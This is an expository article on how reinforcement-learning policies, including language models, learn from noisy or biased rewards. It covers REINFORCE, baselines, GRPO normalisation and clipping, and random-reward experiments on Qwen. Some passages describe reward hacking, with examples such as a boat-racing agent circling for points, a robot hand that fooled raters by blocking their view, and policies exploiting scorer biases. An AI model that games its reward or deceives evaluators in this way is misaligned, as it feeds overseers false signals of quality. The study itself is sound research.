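# Can a trained policy exploit noise in its reward signal?

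## How a policy learns from sampled and noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number that rates it, called the reward, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers apply the method to large language models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to make the models more helpful in conversation or better at mathematics and programming. The reward is nearly always an estimate, because human raters disagree, programs that check answers make mistakes, and developers can check only some of what a model writes. Some errors in the reward do little more than slow training, but others let the reward rise while the quality of the work stays the same or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

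### The training loop

In each round of training, the training program draws a prompt from a stored collection, such as a request for a short essay on tides. The model writes several essays, which differ because it chooses each word with some randomness. A scorer marks the essays, and the program uses the marks to estimate which small change to the model's parameters would raise the average mark. It makes that change and draws the next prompt, repeating the process many times.

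The model in this loop is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for any given input. In robotics, an action changes the situation the robot faces next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this is usually not true of language models. One prompt and one completion make up a whole episode, and a single reward covers the full response, so the reward does not show which sentence of the essay earned it.

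Training is meant to raise the policy's *expected reward*, the average reward over all possible outputs, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each one. Suppose the policy can write only two essays on tides, a plain one that deserves 6 points and an ornate one that deserves 5, and it writes each half the time. Its expected reward is 5.5. The points an essay deserves are its *true reward*, the score a judge who made no errors would give it.

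A real policy has too many possible outputs to compute this average exactly, so the program estimates it from samples. The *bias* of an estimate is the distance between its average and the true value, and its *variance* measures how widely it scatters around its own average. Marking one randomly chosen essay gives 5 or 6, so the estimate is unbiased but always off by half a point. Averaging four essays reduces the typical error to a quarter of a point. If the marker adds an extra point to every essay's mark, the estimate has a bias of one point, which averaging more essays does not remove.

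### From marks to an update

The *policy gradient* is the direction in parameter space that most increases expected reward. The classical way to estimate it is REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. It multiplies each sampled output's reward by the gradient of that output's log-probability, then averages the results. Each output's term in this average pushes that output's probability up in proportion to its reward.

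Suppose one parameter θ sets the policy's probability of writing the ornate essay, which is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the starting value θ = 0, the two essays are equally likely. Sampling the ornate essay gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and sampling the plain one gives −0.5 × 6 = −3. Their average, −0.25, is the correct gradient, and following it makes the ornate essay slightly less likely. But each single-sample estimate is off by 2.75, and the estimate from the ornate essay, which is sampled half the time, has the wrong sign.

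Subtracting a reference value from the reward fixes most of this. With 5.5 as the reference, the ornate essay gives 0.5 × (5 − 5.5) = −0.25 and the plain one gives −0.5 × (6 − 5.5) = −0.25, so both samples now give the correct gradient. In real tasks the variation between samples never cancels this completely, but Lambert shows that a reference value that does not depend on the output can reduce the variance without changing the average gradient. The reward minus the reference value is called the *advantage*.

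Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes its reference value from the samples themselves. *OR Else* (2026) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later applied the group-relative method at larger scale to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The program samples a group of outputs for one prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

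Four essays with marks of 4, 6, 6 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO also uses *clipping*, a limit on how much one update may change an output's probability. Both clipping and dividing by the standard deviation have side effects when the marks are noisy.

### Where the marks come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy using people's judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. Raters typically say which of two outputs they prefer. The *reward model*, a neural network, learns to predict these judgements as a score, and the policy then trains on these scores without raters judging its outputs. InstructGPT,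 the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy in the final stage, according to Lambert. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the submitted code against unit tests, and usually returns a reward of 1 or 0. Lambert and colleagues coined the name in 2024 in their work on the open model Tülu 3, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous.

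The gradient estimate varies by chance even when every essay is marked without error. A batch of prompts may contain mostly easy topics, and the sampled essays may be unusually good or bad for that policy.

The scores add their own errors. Different raters would give the same essay different scores, and one rater may score it differently before and after lunch. Casper and colleagues write feedback as a function of the person, the output and a random noise term, but they stress that raters' mistakes can be correlated and that companies do not draw raters evenly from the public. OpenAI, for example, reported in 2022 that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Averaging the scores from such a pool gives the pool's opinion, which may be biased.

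Programs that check answers also make mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that unit tests never cover every case. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) treats the checker as a noisy channel between true and observed reward, with one error rate for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to a vision model that judges whether a software agent has finished its task.

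Partial checking is another source of noise in the reward. A teacher may mark one essay in five, or read only the first page of each. Casper and colleagues describe a robotics case in which people judged a simulated hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because the raters could not tell this from a real grasp.

### Redrawn, fixed and systematic errors

All of these cases fit one equation: observed reward = true reward + error. The *observed reward* is the score that training uses. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalized this split in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) and argued that a corrupt reward is a harder problem than an ordinary noisy one because its average may be wrong too. The important properties of the error are how it behaves when someone scores the same output again and how it varies from one output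 to another. The two essays on tides, scored by three different scorers, show the differences.

Suppose a new, randomly chosen rater marks each essay, and each rater is equally likely to be two points too generous or two points too harsh. The ornate essay then gets 7 or 3. This is *redrawn noise*, meaning that the error is drawn again at each scoring, and the average of a hundred marks will typically lie within about 0.2 points of the deserved 5. With the reference value of 5.5, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of −1.25 or +0.75. Half of these estimates have the wrong sign, but their average is still −0.25. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove more generally that independent noise with an average of zero leaves the gradient estimate unbiased and adds variance that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

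Suppose one rater marks every essay and always gives the ornate one two extra points. It then scores 7, the plain one scores 6, and the gradient becomes +0.25. The policy moves towards the worse essay, and more marks from the same rater only make that movement more certain. This is a *fixed error*, meaning it is the same every time a given output comes up. It is also a *systematic error*, meaning its average for a given output is not zero and follows a pattern that training can pick up. Timor and colleagues express the mean squared distance between the estimated and true gradients as the variance of a single estimate divided by the number of samples, plus a squared bias that more samples don't reduce. The bias depends on how the average error changes as the policy changes. A rater who gave every essay two extra points would therefore add no bias, because the differences between the scores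 would stay the same.

The last scorer is a network trained on old ratings. It always gives the same essay the same score, so its errors are fixed, even if the old ratings came from a random panel. Suppose the few old essays that opened with a quotation happened to get generous raters. The network may then add a point to every essay that opens with a quotation. This error is systematic, and the policy can exploit it on any topic by learning to open with a quotation. The network may also give another essay an extra half point because of an accident of wording that no similar essay shares. The policy can exploit that error only by learning to write that essay or one extremely close to it.

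Real scorers often combine these errors. If the members of a random panel all prefer ornament, averaging their scores evens out their individual moods but not the preference they share.

A learner cannot detect a fixed error from the scores alone. A rater biased toward ornate prose may give a mediocre ornate essay the same score that a fair rater gives a superb one. Everitt and colleagues proved that every combination of a true reward and a pattern of corruption has a counterpart in which good and bad are swapped but the observations are the same. If every such combination is possible, any learner's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible learner. Telling error from quality therefore requires some outside knowledge, such as a set of outputs whose scores are known to be accurate.

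### What counts as exploitation

*Exploitation* is a shift of the policy towards outputs whose errors are favourable, so that observed reward rises without a matching rise in true reward. The term does not imply intention, because the update rule causes the shift. In reinforcement learning, it also has an older, unrelated meaning, which is choosing options already known to give high reward. Observed reward is true reward plus error, so expected observed reward under the policy is expected true reward plus expected error. Exploitation has occurred over a stretch of training if both expected observed reward and expected error have risen.

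In the example of the rater who loves ornament, the policy's expected observed reward rises from 6.5 to 7 as it moves from an even mix to ornate essays only. Its expected true reward falls from 5.5 to 5, so the expected error doubles from 1 to 2. Everitt and colleagues cite a well-known real case, a boat-racing game in which the trained agent circled a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets, collecting a high score while losing every race.

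Formal definitions of reward hacking are stricter, because they require true reward to fall. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. They show that, across all policies that choose at random among actions, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, so almost every imperfect reward is hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers only substitute rewards that correlate with the true one under a starting policy, and defines hacking as a drop in true reward below what that policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this second definition as the less strict of the two. The ornate essays' true reward of 5 is below the starting policy's 5.5, but the ornament lover's marks don't meet the correlation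 condition, because she gives the worse essay the higher mark. A policy whose observed reward rises by two points while its true reward rises by half a point has plainly gained from errors, but it doesn't meet the second definition either, because its true reward hasn't dropped.

*Slow learning* is a different outcome. Under the random panel, the policy needs more samples to learn, but it still moves towards the plain essay on average, and its expected observed and true rewards rise together.

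In *random drift*, chance in the updates moves the policy, but in no particular direction on average. The purest case replaces the mark with a coin flip. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for GRPO. The advantage of any output then averages zero, but by the paper's formula the typical size of an individual advantage in a group of four is about 0.8. The policy therefore keeps moving, and the true quality of its essays may rise or fall. The expected mark stays at one half whatever the policy writes, so the policy cannot raise it. Some researchers have nevertheless reported better mathematics scores after training on coin flips, and the reason is disputed.

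Slow learning and exploitation can be hard to tell apart. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies with exact gradients, that an output with middling reward can hold a policy near it for an arbitrarily long time if the policy already produces it more often than the best output. An undeserved bonus can make a poor essay hold the policy in this way, even when the best essay still has the highest mark. While the policy mostly writes the poor essay, it is exploiting the error. If it later moves on, the lasting effect is a delay in learning.

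The same analysis shows that many errors hardly matter. An inflated mark on an essay the policy almost never writes has a negligible effect over a limited stretch of training, and a wrong mark below the policy's current average generally doesn't make that essay more likely. Some errors even help, because marking a mediocre essay too low can keep the policy from settling on it. The harm from an error therefore depends on its size, on whether the policy produces the favoured outputs often enough for their marks to shape the updates, and on whether similar outputs are still favoured when they come up again.

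## Why independent, zero-mean noise gives the policy nothing to exploit

The random panel in the earlier example makes errors that average zero for every essay the policy could write. The policy's expected observed reward therefore equals its expected true reward, and no change in the policy can raise one without raising the other. The errors could still push the updates in the wrong direction, so the gradient estimate needs a separate check.

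### The REINFORCE estimate with noisy marks

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes output y, and r(y) the true reward of that output. The expected true reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Only π depends on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) r(y).

The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y). Substituting this turns the sum into an average over outputs drawn from the policy:

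∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)].

REINFORCE estimates this average by sampling outputs. Statisticians call ∇log π(y) the score function, but "score" here does not refer to the scores raters give.

Now replace the true reward with a mark, r(y) + ε, where ε is the error. Because the update is proportional to the mark, the expectation splits in two:

E[(r(y) + ε) ∇log π(y)] = ∇J + E[ε ∇log π(y)].

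To evaluate the last term, fix the output and average over the error first. The score function is then a constant, and the term becomes

Σ π(y) E[ε | y] ∇log π(y),

where E[ε | y] is the mean error for output y. If that mean is zero for every output, each term of the sum is zero, and the expected estimate is exactly ∇J.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), the original REINFORCE paper, allows for random rewards. It defines expected reward as an average over inputs, outputs and the rewards that the environment returns for each input-output pair. It proves that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward if all parameters share a learning rate and the distribution of rewards does not change over time.

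### Conditions on the noise

The mean error has to be zero for each output separately. Suppose a rater adds a point to the ornate essay on tides and takes a point off the plain one. If the policy writes both equally often, her errors average zero. But the ornate essay now scores 6 and the plain one 5, so the gradient changes from −0.25 to +0.25.

The error must also be new each time an output is scored. If the program stores an essay's first mark and reuses it whenever that essay appears again, the error is fixed, even if the mark came from an unbiased panel. Suppose two outputs have true rewards of 1 and 0, and each has one stored, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The worse output gets the higher stored mark about 36% of the time, and in those cases further training moves the policy towards the worse output.

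The proof split the expectation in two because the update was linear in the mark. Suppose the program squared the marks first. An essay that scores 7 or 3 with equal chance would average 29, while an essay that always scores 5 would get 25, so the policy would learn to write essays that raters disagree about. Real training programs rarely square marks, but many use other nonlinear steps, such as clipping marks or dividing them by their standard deviation, and some keep only the output with the highest noisy mark, which is also nonlinear.

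The policy must also be unable to see or influence the error. Suppose the ornate essay deserves a 5 and the plain essay a 6. Half the raters give the ornate essay 7 and the other half give it 3, while all of them mark the plain essay correctly. The errors average zero for both essays, but if the prompt includes the rater's name, the policy can learn to write ornately for the first group and plainly for the second. Its expected mark is then 6.5, but its expected true reward is 5.5, lower than the 6 it would earn by always writing plainly. A policy that could steer its essays towards lenient raters would gain in the same way.

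The noise may be larger for some outputs than for others. *Small steps no more* (2025) analyzes the convergence of the plain gradient method when each action has its own reward distribution, and the update still follows the true gradient on average. Similarly, if an inspector marks a random tenth of the essays, multiplies those marks by ten and gives the rest zero, the errors are large, and larger for better essays, but they average zero for every essay.

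Timor and colleagues make the stronger assumption that errors have equal variance and are independent of one another and of the states and actions so far. Noise can leave the expected gradient unchanged without meeting all of these conditions. Independence between errors matters for the variance, because an error shared by a whole batch of marks, such as one caused by a marker's bad mood, does not average out within that batch.

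### How many samples the noise costs

In a simple example, a policy chooses equally often between two actions whose true rewards are 1 and 0. Each reward carries independent, zero-mean noise ε with a standard deviation of 2. The probability of the better action is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is the logit. The score function is 1 − p = 0.5 for the better action and −p = −0.5 for the worse one. Sampling the better action gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 × (1 + ε), which averages 0.5. Sampling the worse one gives −0.5 × ε, which averages zero. Because each action is sampled half the time, the expected gradient is 0.25, the same as without noise.

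A single-sample estimate is a poor guide to the expected value of 0.25. If the noise is normally distributed, about 40% of such estimates have the wrong sign. The variance of one estimate is 1.0625, of which 0.0625 comes from the random choice of action and 1 from the noise in the reward, so the standard error of an average over n samples is about 1.03/√n. At n = 68, the expected value is two standard errors from zero, and the average has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

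Without noise, the policy would need 4 samples to reach the same threshold. With noise of standard deviation σ, it needs 4 + 16σ² samples, so doubling σ from 2 to 4 raises the number from 68 to 260. Noise that affects the actions unequally also increases the number of samples needed without changing the expected gradient. If only the worse action's reward were noisy, with a standard deviation of 4, the expected gradient would still be 0.25, and the policy would need 132 samples.

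Timor and colleagues give a general bound on the variance that the noise adds. For a single-step task, the added variance is at most the noise variance times the mean squared length of the score function, divided by the number of samples K. In the two-action example, the bound is 4 × 0.25/K = 1/K, which matches the exact figure. When an episode has many steps and each step's reward has its own noise, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and it grows further if later rewards count nearly as much as early ones.

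### Reducing the variance without adding bias

The reference value in the advantage is called a *baseline*. Subtracting a baseline b changes the expected gradient by −b E[∇log π(y)]. That expectation equals Σ ∇π(y), the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add to 1. Williams requires that the baseline not depend on the output it is used to judge. It may depend on the prompt or on past rewards.

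The effect on the variance can be large. If every reward in the two-action example were 10 points higher, the expected gradient would stay at 0.25, but the policy would need 1,828 samples instead of 68. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, proves that for large shifts in reward, the added variance grows with the square of the shift. Subtracting a suitable baseline removes this added variance.

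But a baseline can't remove the raters' noise. In the original example, the best constant baseline is 0.5, and it reduces the number of samples needed only from 68 to 64. It eliminates the variance from the choice of action, but the rest comes from errors that the program can't predict.

The *leave-one-out* baseline, which *Back to Basics* (2024) credits to Kool and colleagues (2019), is convenient for language models. The program samples several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. For four essays with marks of 4, 6, 6 and 8, the baselines are 6.67, 6, 6 and 5.33, and the advantages are −2.67, 0, 0 and 2.67. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves that the estimate is unbiased. Because the samples are independent, another output's reward multiplied by this output's score function averages zero.

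Subtracting the mean of all four marks from each essay's mark would give −2, 0, 0 and 2. As Lambert notes, the leave-one-out advantage is this difference multiplied by K/(K − 1), which is 4/3 here. Including an output's own mark in the mean therefore makes the expected gradient a quarter smaller but doesn't change its direction.

Noise in the other essays' marks also enters the baseline, but the effect is small. In the two-action example, it raises the noise part of the variance from 1/K to 1/(K − 1). Errors shared by the whole group cancel out, such as when a tired rater takes two points off every essay. *Back to Basics* reports that this baseline works much better than a moving average of past rewards, but sampling several outputs for each prompt takes more time.

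Increasing the batch size also reduces the variance. With independent errors, four times as many essays halve the typical error in the gradient.

A developer with a fixed budget for marking can buy more marks or more accurate ones. Timor and colleagues show that the noise part of their variance bound is smallest when the cost of marking an output times the variance of the remaining noise is smallest. If doubling the price of a mark cuts the variance by more than half, the developer should buy the most accurate marks available. If it cuts the variance by less than half, or if some of the noise remains at any price, cheap marks on more outputs are better.

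Doubling the number of independent raters per output doubles the cost of marking it and halves the noise variance, so on a fixed marking budget the noise part of the bound is the same whether the money goes to more raters per output or more outputs. Marking more outputs also reduces the variance from the choice of outputs, so it is better to mark each output once if generating outputs is cheap. In the two-action example, reaching two standard errors takes 68 marks with one mark per output, but 80 marks with four marks on each of 20 outputs.

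### The signal-to-noise ratio as the policy improves

The number of samples a policy needs depends on both the gradient and the noise. Roberts and Tedrake (2008), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied a method that learns by making small random changes to the parameters. They found that the signal-to-noise ratio of its gradient estimate predicted long-term learning well. They also increased this ratio by changing how the method samples, and learning improved substantially even though the change added a bias in one case.

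The ratio changes during training. In the two-action example, the expected gradient is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the policy settles on one action. The noise in the update also shrinks, but more slowly, so learning slows down as the policy improves. The policy needs 68 samples at p = 0.5, about 178 at p = 0.9 and about 1,600 at p = 0.99.

Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied this in control problems, where a policy steers a physical system. They divided the variance of the gradient estimate by the squared length of the true gradient, and computed this noise-to-signal ratio exactly for linear and polynomial systems. Their policies add normally distributed noise to each action. The best policy in their linear problems adds none, but the ratio can grow without limit as a policy's noise shrinks. For one-step linear problems,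 the ratio grows in proportion to the spread of starting positions divided by the variance of the policy's noise.

The optimisation runs fit the calculation. On a simple linear system simulated for 30 steps, optimisation with the exact gradient reached the optimum smoothly, while two standard methods using sampled gradients began to oscillate near it. On a quadratic system, small batches and large learning rates sometimes led to a sudden collapse. A single inaccurate step near the optimum reduced the policy's own noise, which raised the ratio further and made the next steps less reliable. The pattern also appeared with small neural networks, where Han and Yang estimated the ratio by simulation.

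The rewards in these experiments were exact, so all the variance came from the policy's actions and the starting positions. Noise in the rewards would add more. Han and Yang did not study baselines or language models, and their figures should not be applied to either. In their linear problems the absolute variance can grow without limit, but in the two-action example, where the policy chooses from a list as a language model does, it falls to zero as the policy becomes certain.

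### Random drift and early commitment

An unbiased gradient estimate is right on average over all the samples a training run might draw, but each run draws only one sequence of them. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions that both have a true reward of zero, so the expected gradient is zero. With noise of standard deviation 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update still moves the logit by about 0.1 in a random direction. After 100 updates, the logit has typically moved by nearly 1, and a policy that started at 50% may choose one action about 70% of the time.

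Independent, zero-mean noise makes the policy drift randomly. These movements cancel out across many runs, leaving the policy's expected reward unchanged. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a language model on random rewards using the leave-one-out method, its performance stayed flat.

When one action is better by a full point, the difference in reward eventually moves the policy more than random drift does. After 10 updates of one sample each, the expected movement of the logit is about 0.25 and the typical random movement is about 0.3. After 100 updates, following the exact gradient would lead the policy to choose the better action 87% of the time, which is further than chance alone usually moves it.

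Chance does more harm when early luck affects which actions the policy tries next. If bad luck makes the policy choose a good action less often, it has fewer chances to correct the mistake. Williams described this in 1992 for an old learning rule, linear reward-inaction, which makes an action more likely when it earns a reward and otherwise leaves the probabilities unchanged. On average, the rule always moves the policy towards the better action, but there is always some chance that the policy settles permanently on the worse one. He compared it to a biased random walk between two barriers. For example, a walk that starts three steps from each barrier and goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4 ends at the lower barrier about 23% of the time.

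The baseline strongly affects this risk. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on two actions with exact rewards of 1 and 0 in *Beyond variance reduction*. They used the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that in this case divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, and set the baseline to −1. Both actions then have positive advantages, 2 and 1, so whichever action the policy samples becomes more likely. The average update still favours the better action. But out of 100 runs of 200 steps, the share that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the learning rate increased across the three values they tried.

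Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour and show that variance does not explain it. They moved the lowest-variance baseline up or down by the same amount, which gives two estimates with equal variance. In a task with three actions and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all 15 runs with the higher one reached the best, though sometimes more slowly. They also proved that, on this task, the lowest-variance baseline can leave the policy permanently on a worse action, while a baseline between the two highest rewards guarantees that the policy reaches the best action, despite having larger variance. They saw similar effects in a simulated grid of four rooms, where an agent whose baseline was too low got stuck and never reached a goal.

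How fast a policy becomes certain explains much of the difference between methods. Suppose the policy keeps sampling the worse action, and the better action's probability starts at 1/2 and halves each time. The chance of never trying the better action is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, or about 29%. If its probability instead falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, that chance shrinks towards zero, so the policy will eventually try it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this speed as a *committal rate*, and cites earlier work suggesting that a baseline's effect on this rate may matter more than its effect on variance.

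A softmax policy, which computes action probabilities from one parameter per action, doesn't get stuck on one action when trained with the plain gradient. As an action's probability approaches 1, its updates shrink, so the policy always samples another action eventually. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that this method converges to the best action if the learning rate is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* extended the result to any constant learning rate, provided that the noisy rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward.

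These theorems describe the result of unlimited training on a finite list of actions, and a real run may end long before reaching it. In the two-action example, a policy that chooses the better action only 1% of the time needs about 2,000 samples before the expected gradient is two standard errors from zero. Chung and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient eventually leads the policy to the better of two actions, but in their experiments a negative baseline could leave the policy near the worse one.

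One remedy is to sample actions from a separate distribution that keeps giving every action some probability, and to reweight the rewards so that the expected gradient stays the same. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient then reaches the best action with any bounded baseline, even when the rewards are noisy, provided that the sampling probability of the rarest action does not shrink too quickly. In their three-action example, this method increased the variance while the policy still spread its probability across actions, and reduced it when the policy almost always chose the same action, which is when the plain method is most likely to get stuck. A bonus for varied behaviour also helps keep the policy from settling on an action too early, but it prevents the policy from settling completely on the best one.

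## How normalisation and clipping turn noise into bias

Zero-mean noise leaves the average update unchanged only if the update is proportional to the mark. GRPO breaks this condition both by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the noisy marks, and by blocking some updates depending on the advantage's sign.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's advantage is (r − m) / s, where r is the output's mark, m is the group's mean mark and s is its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the direction of the average update, but dividing by s can, because an unusually high mark raises s for the whole group and so reduces its own weight.

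This is clearest in groups of two. When the two marks differ, the mean lies halfway between them and the standard deviation is half the difference. The higher mark therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, whether they differ by nine points or a tenth of a point.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions. Action A has a true reward of 0.9 and always scores 0.9. Action B has a true reward of 1, but scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. B's score averages 1, so its error averages zero. If training samples actions in pairs, only pairs containing both A and B affect the policy, because the two updates cancel when the actions are the same.

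| B's mark | How often | B's leave-one-out advantage | B's GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | +9.1 | +1 |
| 0 | 90% | −0.9 | −1 |
| Average | | +0.1 | −0.8 |

The leave-one-out method subtracts the other action's mark, so it favours B by 0.1 on average, which is the true difference. GRPO uses only which action got the higher mark, and that is A nine times out of ten. If the policy starts by choosing both actions equally often, the expected gradient for B's logit is +0.025 under the leave-one-out method and −0.2 under GRPO. Training with GRPO therefore moves the policy towards A, the worse action.

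The policy's expected observed reward falls from 0.95 to 0.9 along with its true reward, so this is not exploitation. A developer could notice the drop by averaging enough training marks. But the marks of the even mix have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the developer would have to average about 7,200 of them for the drop of 0.05 to reach two standard errors.

Increasing the group size reduces the bias only slowly. With groups of 16 and an even mix of actions, about 44% of groups contain no reward of 10, and the average update still favours A. In very large groups, the standard deviation hardly varies between groups, so dividing by it only rescales the update, and the average update favours B again.

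In this example, only B has noise, and that noise is lopsided. If the errors are independent and either symmetric around zero or drawn from the same distribution for both actions, the better action scores higher in a pair at least as often as it scores lower.

Marks of 0 and 1 also avoid the problem in groups of two, because any two different marks are equally far apart. In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. If one of 16 answers to a hard problem gets a 1, the standard deviation is 0.24 and that answer's advantage is 3.87. If half the answers get a 1, each of those has an advantage of 1. A wrong answer also gets 3.87 if it is the only one of the 16 that the checker accepts.

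The division can make exploitation easier when the error is systematic. Suppose four essays all deserve 6 points, but the scorer gives an extra hundredth of a point to the one that opens with a quotation. That essay gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values a 100-point bonus would produce. The policy can then quickly learn to open with quotations on any topic where its essays are otherwise equally good, whereas the bonus would hardly affect the update without the division. Liu and colleagues removed the division in a 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO.

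### The clipped objective

GRPO takes its clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Generating outputs is slow, so the training program often makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the outputs. The program corrects for this with a ratio for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

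ρ = the token's current probability / its probability when the policy wrote the output.

PPO and GRPO both maximise the average, over the sampled tokens, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

Here A is the advantage. PPO computes it with a second network that predicts rewards, while GRPO computes it from the group. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

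Because the objective takes the minimum, when the advantage is positive the program stops raising a token's probability once its ratio passes 1.2, and when the advantage is negative it stops lowering the probability once the ratio is below 0.8. Updates that would bring the ratio back towards 1 always go through.

When a token's probability ratio is within the clipping limits, the update is proportional to the advantage, so zero-mean noise averages out. Outside the limits, the sign of the advantage determines whether there is any update. Suppose the ratio is 1.3 and the advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The positive advantage has no effect and the negative one lowers the token's probability, so the average update is downwards. At a ratio of 0.7, only the positive advantage has an effect, so the average update is upwards.

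The first update on each batch has no such bias, because every ratio is still exactly 1. If the program makes only one update per batch, clipping never takes effect.

### The proposed bias towards likely tokens

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this asymmetry to explain how random rewards could move a policy in a consistent direction. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token that is already very likely can never reach the upper limit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02. The token can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where the average update raises its probability. Clipping can therefore raise this token's probability on average but not lower it.

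A token's probability of 0.02 can easily rise past its upper limit of 0.024, after which the average update lowers it. It can also fall below its lower limit, so the average effect depends on which limit it crosses more often. Wu and colleagues also consider a token with a probability of 0.5, which they expect to stay between its limits of 0.4 and 0.6 under small random updates. The bias is zero between those limits.

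The upper limit also restricts unlikely tokens when the rewards are accurate. It lets a token with probability 0.6 gain up to 0.12, but a token with probability 0.01 only 0.002. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* connects the random-reward results to earlier work that identified this problem and proposed a looser upper limit, called Clip-Higher. Wu and colleagues call the effect "exploitation bias", using exploitation in its older sense of choosing what the policy already favours.

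If the bias is large enough, training on random rewards should make the policy give its usual answers even more often. This would improve its performance only if those answers were better than its unusual ones.

### Higher scores from random rewards

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. They gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

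On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other kinds of reward changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The result also held for unfair coins. Chances of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 of getting a 1 eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, while a chance of zero changed nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation helps explain why such rare rewards could have an effect. With 128 prompts per batch and a group of 16 answers per prompt, a chance of 0.001 puts a 1 in only about two groups per batch, but the answer that receives it usually gets the maximum advantage of 3.87.

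Random and other uninformative rewards generally either left the performance of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models flat or made it worse. Wu and colleagues independently reproduced the rise on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found little benefit or even harm for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

Shao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's gain to a behaviour they call *code reasoning*. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. During training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points.

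A prompt can produce much of the same gain without any training. When Shao and colleagues forced Qwen to begin with a sentence saying it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points, to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. Most of Qwen's gain from random rewards evidently came from mathematics it could already do.

One experiment tested the clipping explanation by removing clipping in three ways: switching it off in the program and, in two other sets of runs, changing the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. The clipped run improved and used more code, while the unclipped runs did not show the same pattern over 650 steps. But further unclipped runs with different random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The results support a role for clipping, but they also mean that chance alone can produce large changes.

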